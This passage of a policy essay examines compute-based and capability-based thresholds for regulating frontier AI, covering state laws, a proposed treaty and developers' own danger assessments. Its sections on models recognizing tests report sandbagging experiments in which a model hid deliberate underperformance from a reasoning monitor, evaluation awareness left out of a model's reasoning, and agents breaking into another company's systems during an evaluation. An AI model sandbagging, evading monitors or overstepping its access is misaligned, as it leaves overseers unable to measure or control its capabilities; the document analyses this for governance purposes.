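Most AI cutoffs so far use training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It set the cutoff at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when the order was issued.

Three American states have since adopted the higher number. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Illinois became the third state to pass such a law, after California and New York, when its governor signed a bill on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety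 Law*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that all three use the same line, and that the Illinois law and New York's amended act take effect on 1 January 2027. All three add heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. (The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations.)

These laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't forbid anyone to train a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards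 AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 operations.

The MIRI ban therefore starts at a hundredth of the compute at which the state laws require a safety plan. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can already download, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They set the threshold low because they think setting it too high would have very bad consequences.

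Other treaty proposals use compute thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets one threshold for a moratorium and another for regulation, and *New AI safety treaty paper out* announces a proposal to require strict oversight above a threshold.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers use the number of training operations as a proxy for capability because models have tended to become more capable as developers trained them with more compute, and because a developer can estimate the number before training starts.

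The timing matters most for a treaty that aims to prevent dangerous models from existing. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments must also control how people use it, which would take much more intrusive measures. Compute is also hard to hide, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few manufacturers.

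When California's Department of Technology considers revising SB 53's definitions, it must take into account whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, which are close to what Diver called transparency and accessibility. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise concludes that compute, though imperfect, is the best available threshold because it is clear, measurable and verifiable.

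Numerical cutoffs have difficulty with congruence, the remaining quality Diver describes, because a developer can count its operations perfectly and still learn little about whether the model is dangerous.

### How one cutoff can be too low and too high

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above a compute cutoff. Better algorithms and data also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so dangerous models can appear below the cutoff. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes from these trends that a well-chosen compute cutoff will soon become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

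The first trend is visible at 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above that line, and about 30 models had passed it by 2025, according to MIRI. As an example of the second trend, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of pictures fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall, or nearly fourfold a year, though part of it came from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms.

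Suppose that a dangerous capability takes exactly 10^26 operations when governments adopt the cutoff, and that this much compute costs $100 million. If the price of compute halves every two years and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three every year, these figures change as follows.

| Years since adoption | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed for the capability | Cost of the capability |
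|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2 | $50 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million |
| 4 | $25 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | about $310,000 |

After four years, the treaty still covers companies that spend $25 million on a training run, but a university laboratory could build the dangerous model for the price of a house and stay far below the cutoff.

It's less obvious that the cutoff now covers models it shouldn't. A model trained with 10^26 operations in the fourth year would probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount at the start, and it doesn't become harmless because many companies have one. There would have to be another reason to call its listing a mistake. The cutoff may have been too cautious to begin with, people may have since built defences, or the capability may be so widely available that controlling it in a few large companies no longer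 achieves anything. The last of these was the complaint about supercomputers.

### How long a tenfold margin lasts

Drafters might try to allow for more efficient training by leaving a margin. If they believe that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations, they can set the cutoff at 10^25. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this tenfold margin lasts log 10 / log r years.

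Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year, based on historical trends. Other published estimates are higher, and the margin depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | about 7 months | about 1.1 years |

The state laws' cutoff and the threshold for MIRI's ban differ by a factor of 100. Even at the slowest of these rates, that margin lasts only about as long as the Stockholm Convention's parties took to list chlorpyrifos after its nomination.

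Averages also hide sudden jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of progress at a factor of three a year. A jump like this could use up a margin without the warning that a gradual trend would give governments.

MIRI's draft agreement would slow this trend by restricting research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise the limits on compute would have to keep falling. It would also limit unmonitored chip clusters to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. If training efficiency tripled each year, that limit would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years to keep the same control over what people could train. One or two years later, it would have to fall to the capacity of an ordinary home computer, since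 MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

A compute cutoff works because dangerous training needs many chips, which are hard to hide. If such training comes to need only a few, lowering the cutoff will make the rule impossible to enforce, so even perfectly timed revisions would not keep it working forever. Banning research might postpone this, but the ban would need its own definition of dangerous research. MIRI's definition includes methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities", which is a standard.

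### What the operation count leaves out

The estimates above treat training compute as a single quantity, but developers now spend compute in several ways, and it isn't always clear which ones count. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, used to account for 90 to 99% of the total. More compute at that stage meant a larger model, more data and usually a more capable result. Developers now also use other methods, such as training on synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

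SB 53's definition covers part of this, since it includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It does not mention the compute used to generate training data or to build the larger model from which a smaller one learns. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it private, then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25. The large model is over the cutoff. The small one is over it only if the two figures are added together, and the text doesn't make clear whether they should be. The pesticide cutoffs had the same kind of gap because they didn't specify a temperature, and in both cases the gap makes the rule partly a standard.

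Newer, more capable models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the company's earlier GPT-4.5. If so, a compute cutoff between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its more capable successor. A single pair of models can't refute the general relationship between compute and capability, which has held over many orders of magnitude. But a cutoff has to sort individual models, and a trend that holds on average over factors of a thousand may be of little help in comparing two models whose training compute differs by a factor of two.

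A cutoff on training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model. Many recent models solve harder problems if they work on them for longer. Scher and colleagues trace this approach to OpenAI's o-series and regard it as an early sign that training compute may matter less. A customer who pays for a week of computing per question may be able to do things that a customer who pays for a minute can't, even though both use the same model, with the same training compute. A treaty could also cap the compute used to run models, but enforcing that cap would require monitoring millions of users, not just a few training runs.

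### Raise the line or lower it?

An outdated cutoff could well need to rise under SB 53 but fall under a treaty on dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend definitions that keep the law focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That frontier moves up as the leading companies spend more, so the cutoff should rise. A treaty to control the ability to break into protected networks would need to cover models with that ability whether or not they are among the best in the world. Its cutoff should fall as training becomes more efficient.

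Suppose that after two years the leading companies are training models with 10^27 operations, and a dangerous capability that used to take 10^26 takes 10^25. A cutoff that follows the frontier would then be a hundred times as high as one that follows the compute needed for the capability. Models between the two cutoffs would be older or cheaper ones that still have the capability the drafters were worried about. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

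The computing cutoff in SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, would have risen automatically as computing got cheaper. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of computing. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when the law began and the price halved every two years, a model would need more than 4 × 10^26 operations to be covered after four years. This would have spared small companies a growing burden, but it would also have exempted the cheap models flagged as a concern in the previous table.

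Laws and bills differ a good deal in how quickly their cutoffs can be changed. SB 53 calls for annual recommendations, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them. An analysis from the California Legislature describes the bill as letting the Attorney General adjust its scope, but the enacted text's section on updating does not include that power. SB 1047 would have let a new state body set the compute cutoff from 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, calls for annual reports from 2029 that may recommend changes to the law.

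The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure. A technical body may update the thresholds, subject to a veto by an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. The body's director-general can also make an emergency change for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Governments would review the whole agreement every three years. If a treaty's cutoff could change only at such reviews, the compute needed to reach a given capability could fall a long way between them.

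| Time between decisions | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 60-fold |
| Two years (the usual gap between Stockholm conferences) | 9-fold | 36-fold | 3,600-fold |
| Three years (MIRI's review conferences) | 27-fold | 216-fold | 216,000-fold |

One year at the highest rate would use up most of a hundredfold margin, though that rate seems very unlikely to continue for three years.

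Fast legal procedures don't guarantee fast decisions. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply. The department didn't announce a rule against the modified chips until October 2023. It then waived the usual waiting period, so the rule took effect in less than a week.

Drafters could avoid repeated decisions by scheduling changes to the cutoff in advance. For example, it might begin at 10^26 and fall by a factor of three every January. This would still be a rule in Kaplow's sense, because its content for every future year would be settled in advance, but it would rely on a prediction of how fast required compute falls. If required compute actually fell by a factor of six a year, the cutoff would be eight times too high after three years, whereas a fixed cutoff would be 216 times too high.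 If efficiency stopped improving, the scheduled cutoff would cover more and more harmless models until someone halted the reductions.

Constant revision also has drawbacks. Shavell, a law professor at Harvard, argues that when people have already complied with a rule, society may gain less from changing it. A factory that has bought equipment to meet one pollution limit may have to replace it to meet another. This seems a weak argument for leaving a compute cutoff alone when compliance mostly means writing a new report for each model. It would be stronger under MIRI's agreement, since governments would already have moved large numbers of chips into monitored buildings to comply with the 16-chip limit.

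### Cutoffs on what a model can do

A treaty could avoid much of this trouble by testing capability directly. A model that passed a test of breaking into protected networks, for example, would meet the criterion whether its training took 10^24 or 10^27 operations. Better algorithms wouldn't undermine the cutoff, and drafters wouldn't need to lower it as training became cheaper. But the treaty would give no advance notice, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Drafters would also have to specify how to run the test, because that can determine whether a model passes.

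METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model that sometimes cheats on the longer tasks could, to use invented figures, have a horizon of 10 hours if the testers count cheating as failure and 100 hours if they count it as success.

If a treaty listed models with a horizon above 40 hours (about a working week), this model would be either well below the cutoff or far above it. Even a much smaller difference can matter, as the temperature correction did for the German pesticides.

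How to score cheating depends on which hazard the treaty is about. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do the job honestly should count cheating as a failure. But if a model passes by finding a flaw in the testing software, a committee worried about hacking would not want to score that as zero, because it is some evidence that the model can hack. A general-purpose horizon may therefore be a poor listing criterion even if METR's measurements improve.

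The software used to run a model can matter as much as the scoring. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with the testers' standard software and 95% with software its developer designed to help it keep track of its work. The same model would then miss an 80% cutoff in the first test and meet it in the second.

Drafters could settle this by naming the test software in the treaty. That makes results comparable between developers, but users will also use other software, so the test could miss a capability that they will have in practice. If drafters instead require "the best available software", somebody has to decide what is best, and the most important part of the cutoff becomes a standard. A model could also exceed the limit months after its release, without further training, because someone wrote better software for it.

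Tests also become less useful over time. Once most new models score close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish the models that governments should worry about from the rest, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model on them. A new test needs a new pass mark, and nobody can calculate it from the old one, as they could with a cutoff measured in operations. Capability cutoffs therefore also need frequent revision, even though the level of danger they measure stays the same.

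### Compute as a first filter

Compute cutoffs tend to go out of date, and critics raise other objections too. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general-purpose one, or more. It adds that states may become attached to compute and respond more slowly to technical change. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, warns that developers may game the cutoffs and that regulators may spend their time on models that are no riskier than those below the cutoff. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, but its requests for cutoffs that adjust over time and clearer ways of counting operations are sensible.

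Compute cutoffs can miss small models that do serious harm, but this is partly an objection to the purpose of the laws. A biased hiring system can do serious damage with very little compute, but a treaty on the ability to build weapons or break into networks isn't meant to prevent that damage. Missing a hazard that the drafters left to other laws is not a flaw in the cutoff. The objection is much stronger when a small model has a capability that the treaty is meant to control.

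Most defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger accurately. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls it an imperfect proxy that should never by itself determine whether a developer may release a model. On this view, crossing the threshold should only lead to further scrutiny. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also describes the threshold as a trigger for reporting and evaluation, and a 2025 edition calls for a way to update it. LawAI thinks that every threshold will become obsolete but that lawmakers need one anyway, so ease of updating should be central to the design.

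Transformer suggests raising the threshold gradually. It argues that capabilities have tended to arrive in waves, with several companies producing similar models from similar amounts of compute. Governments could therefore examine one wave and, if they found nothing dangerous, raise the threshold to the next. This plan was reasonable when compute and capability rose together, and it would have spared many harmless models from review. But the essay appears to predate GPT-5, whose training compute does not fit the assumption that the next wave will need more. A model that improves without using more compute would never reach the raised threshold.

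Using compute as a filter reduces the harm from over-inclusion, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to pay for some tests before carrying on. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, so even a fairly low threshold would have given a committee a manageable number of cases.

A training-compute filter misses dangerous models that fall below its cutoff. The chemical industry's proposed cutoffs for setting priorities had the same problem. The compute cutoff should therefore start low and fall as training becomes more efficient, until there are too many models to examine or training runs use too few chips to be detected. After that, a government will learn about dangerous models only if someone has a reason other than size to examine them.

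## Can experts judge AI capabilities consistently and in time?

Whatever prompts a model's examination, someone must then decide whether the model is dangerous. The leading AI developers already decide this for their own models. They describe a dangerous threshold in words, and a panel judges whether a model has reached it. These thresholds are standards in Kaplow's sense, and they are the best evidence so far of how a phrase like "otherwise sufficiently dangerous" would work in practice.

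OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High capability makes known routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical one creates a route with no precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

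A model can meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in two ways. With suitable tools and "without human intervention", it can find and exploit both minor and severe zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or, given only a general goal, it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The panel must use considerable judgment to apply several of these terms.

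| Word or phrase | What the panel has to decide |
|---|---|
| "many" | How many successes are enough, and how different the targets must be |
| "hardened" | Which defences a target must have switched on during the test |
| "critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only things like power grids |
| "without human intervention" | Whether a person may correct the model's choice of target |
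| "novel" | How far an attack must differ from known ones |

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The decision about the threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group then advises the company's leadership on safeguards, and the leadership makes the final decision.

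The framework also has something close to a treaty's listing criterion. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, testers can measure it, the outcome would be unattainable without advanced AI, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear weapons to a lesser category, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. The measurement requirement is awkward because a dangerous capability may go untracked if no test for it exists.

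### Astra and the Critical threshold

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, for a few days and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and monitored the rest. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it still called the evidence preliminary. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), 25 days after the first announcement.

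OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. That score would clear any cutoff, but OpenAI discounted it because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that version, Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

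Experts at OpenAI then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened configuration of the operating system within 12 hours.

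Irregular, an AI security company, tested Astra separately. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found new attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results may not contradict each other. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, and OpenAI let up to 64 copies of the model work together for many hours. OpenAI has withheld the names and configurations of its targets to protect users, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular would have called them fully hardened. It is also hard to call one browser and one operating system "many", unless the panel counts the flaws Astra found elsewhere. A strict reader could have concluded that Astra fell short.

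OpenAI chose the higher rating, even though it brought delays and extra safeguards. The company warned that these safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is some evidence against the view that a company will always interpret a vague threshold in its own favour, though a company can also profit from a reputation for having the most capable model.

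OpenAI also decided quickly. By comparison, the Stockholm Convention's committee took two years and eight months to go from screening chlorpyrifos to recommending its listing. OpenAI's task was easier because it owned the model, ran the laboratory and didn't need any government's vote. It also took precautions as soon as it had serious doubts, which made the remaining 25 days less risky.

Events in July fit this favourable picture less well. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The break-in suggests that OpenAI's precautions for models below that level were too weak. It doesn't prove that the panel had missed a Critical model, because it fell far short of severe harm as the framework defines it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier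 AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons and CB-2 covers help with new ones. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave the company's judgement of its most capable model so far. (Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, and Mythos 5 is a version with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.)

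Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

These two statements are compatible if CB-2 requires more than significant help. When Anthropic assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, it described CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". It considers the need for such talent the main obstacle to developing new weapons. A government laboratory that already employs such experts might work much faster with the model even if the model couldn't replace them. The same evidence could therefore fall short of CB-2 but meet a treaty criterion that required only that AI would significantly increase the danger.

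Anthropic's tests for CB-2 included designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly. jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the card, also describes a tabletop study in which teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. If that is accurate, the model came uncomfortably close to replacing expert talent in planning, but the study didn't test laboratory work, where a good plan can still fail.

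Anthropic made the decision itself and published it along with the model, so there is no public record of how long the panel took or whether its members disagreed. METR, which also measures time horizons, checked a separate finding about AI research and reached a conclusion consistent with it. The Center for AI Safety contributed to one of the CB-1 tests. The CB-2 decision was the closest call, but the card's summary cites no outside check of it.

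In September, Anthropic again placed its newest model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". OpenAI's biological thresholds are similar. High covers helping novices make known weapons, and Critical covers helping experts create new ones. OpenAI judged Astra to be High but not Critical. It is mildly reassuring that two companies reached similar findings about their best models within three months, but neither panel assessed the other's model, so this doesn't really test whether the panels would agree.

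### A laboratory trial with two readings

Most biological tests measure how well a model answers questions, while the thresholds concern what people could do with the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use leading AI models as well, with the models' safety filters switched off. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the procedures.

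The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks: grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). Scientists usually call an effect significant only if that figure is below 5%. A treaty that listed a capability only after a significant trial result would therefore not list this one.

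But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rate, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times out of three.

Other results favoured AI. Participants who had it were more likely to complete 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them succeeded (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), though the difference in success rates just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Even with a fixed cutoff, the verdict on this task would depend on how the drafters had told analysts to treat dropouts.

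Hong and colleagues later combined the results from the trial's five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled the success rate.

A committee that weighed all this would probably conclude that the models gave novices modest help and were unlikely to have made them several times as successful. It should not count the evidence twice, though, since the steps, the times and the combined estimate all come from the same 153 people. Hong and colleagues also chose the combined analysis after seeing how few participants had finished. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the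 design.

Experts who agreed on the size of the effect could still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful" help to novices, and the trial can't show whether a 1.42-fold improvement is meaningful. A committee worried about mass casualties might decide that it is, while another might point out that about 95% of participants with AI failed to complete the core tasks.

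The trial was also slow compared with AI development. It ended in August 2025, and the results were published the following February. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while participants were still in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that newer systems could do. A committee that required evidence of this quality would probably get it only after newer models had been released.

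### Precautionary ratings

A panel can avoid waiting for better evidence by treating a model as dangerous until that evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI did this with Astra's biological capabilities. It compared Astra's scores on four tests for the High threshold with those of human experts. Astra refused some questions, but it may still have known the answers, so OpenAI also calculated each score as if every refusal were correct.

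| Test | Threshold score | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the four threshold scores on its actual answers and three when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI used the higher scores and rated the model High as a precaution, but accepted that laboratory studies might later change its assessment. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own virology test and got a similar score of 57.8%.

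OpenAI was more confident that Astra had not reached Critical. The model fell short on all four current tests, and on one it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But three of the tests were new, and OpenAI said choosing threshold scores for them was difficult. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. A panel that sets a numerical threshold also has to use judgement to choose the number.

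Precaution works best while the panel can still clear some models. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests for High may now be too easy to distinguish between models. If every new model passes the tests, "cannot rule out" will apply to all of them, and the panel will need harder tests or laboratory trials to identify those that need stronger safeguards.

### Judging a model by an earlier one

Panels can save time by relying on earlier decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, because Mythos 5 had not reached it and Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Fable 5. These decisions work like the precedents Kaplow describes.

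Judging a new model by comparing it with an older one is reasonable when the new model is weaker in every relevant respect, although any mistake in judging the old model carries over to the new one. It's less safe when the new model is slightly stronger. Suppose each model is 10% more capable than the last and the panel regards 10% as too small to matter. After eight releases, capability has more than doubled, but the panel has never found a change that matters. A panel can guard against this by comparing each model with the same early model instead of its immediate predecessor.

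Panels will probably need such shortcuts because decisions are coming quickly. By 27 October, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, its second model at the Critical cyber level, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The model kept the protections built for Astra, cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra, and was available to subscribers on several plans. OpenAI had therefore released two Critical models in eight weeks, while the Stockholm Convention's parties have added about one and a half chemicals a year.

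### Models that recognize a test

AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and one that did could deliberately perform badly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being under evaluation and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. A pesticide may also behave differently in tests, such as by breaking down more slowly in a laboratory than in a field, but it cannot recognize that it is being tested.

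OpenAI tested how well Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. Researchers told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would do this unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that the company probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried.

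Deliberate underperformance can make a dangerous model look safe. It could therefore cast doubt on the finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but not on the Critical finding for Astra, because a model can't break into a browser by underperforming. The framework's answer is either to test in a way that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. Both require experts to judge how much the model might be underperforming.

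### Rewriting the standard

A panel can apply a threshold consistently and still achieve little if the company changes what it does when a model reaches that threshold. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Semafor, the change was meant to avoid slowing development.

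A serious argument for such a change is that if the most careful company stops while others carry on, a less careful one will still develop the dangerous capability. On similar reasoning, OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

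But by this reasoning, a company may break its promise when competition makes it hard to keep. A treaty could address this problem better than a company's promise because it would also bind competitors.

OpenAI has also been slow to revise its framework. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI rated Astra, and later Terra, under the old version. Changing the wording halfway through the assessment would have looked worse. Still, OpenAI decides when to rewrite the standard as well as how to apply it, a power the Stockholm Convention's committee doesn't have over Annex D.

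### Who checks the panel

Developers know their models best and have the computers and staff to test them, but they lose money when a finding delays a release. This conflict of interest is more direct than that of treaty committee members who may favour an industry at home. The independence of the testing staff therefore matters, but outsiders have trouble judging it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained.

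Outside evaluators help, but OpenAI decides when to use them. Under its framework, the company will arrange independent tests of a model's capabilities if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". The evaluators may also get too little time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested features of Astra that could help the model evade monitoring, but the institute couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent and warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

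Publishing the reasons for a decision lets people outside the company challenge it. OpenAI published Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets alongside its own more alarming results, so readers can see how much the decision depends on what counts as "hardened". Secrecy limits this scrutiny, but OpenAI can't safely publish working attacks on software that millions of people use. A treaty committee would need members cleared to see the confidential evidence, or testers who could repeat the experiments without revealing the details.

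Governments that adopted a numerical limit on AI capability would still need someone other than the developer to test models against it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had calculated its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside the company could verify them.

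## How can a criterion combine a cutoff with judgement?

OpenAI's panel starts with test scores and then makes a judgement, and a treaty could also combine numbers with judgement. It could let experts list things that fall below a cutoff, or let producers argue that something above it is harmless. It could use the cutoff only to choose what experts review, list things provisionally while experts study them, or change the cutoff on a schedule. These designs differ mainly in who has to act when the cutoff misclassifies something.

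| Design | Who decides | Error it reduces | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff with an open-ended alternative | The committee, for nominated candidates below the cutoff | Under-inclusion | Over-inclusion |
| Presumptive rule | The regulator, after a producer asks for an exception | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion, if a bad argument succeeds |
| Loose cutoff, then full review | The committee, for everything above the cutoff | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion, if reviewers clear a hazard |
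| Provisional listing | A small body at first, the conference later | Under-inclusion during the review | Temporary over-inclusion |
| Moving cutoff | The drafters through a formula, or a technical body on a set date | Both errors, where they come from an outdated number | Either error, if the forecast is wrong |

### Listing something that falls below the number

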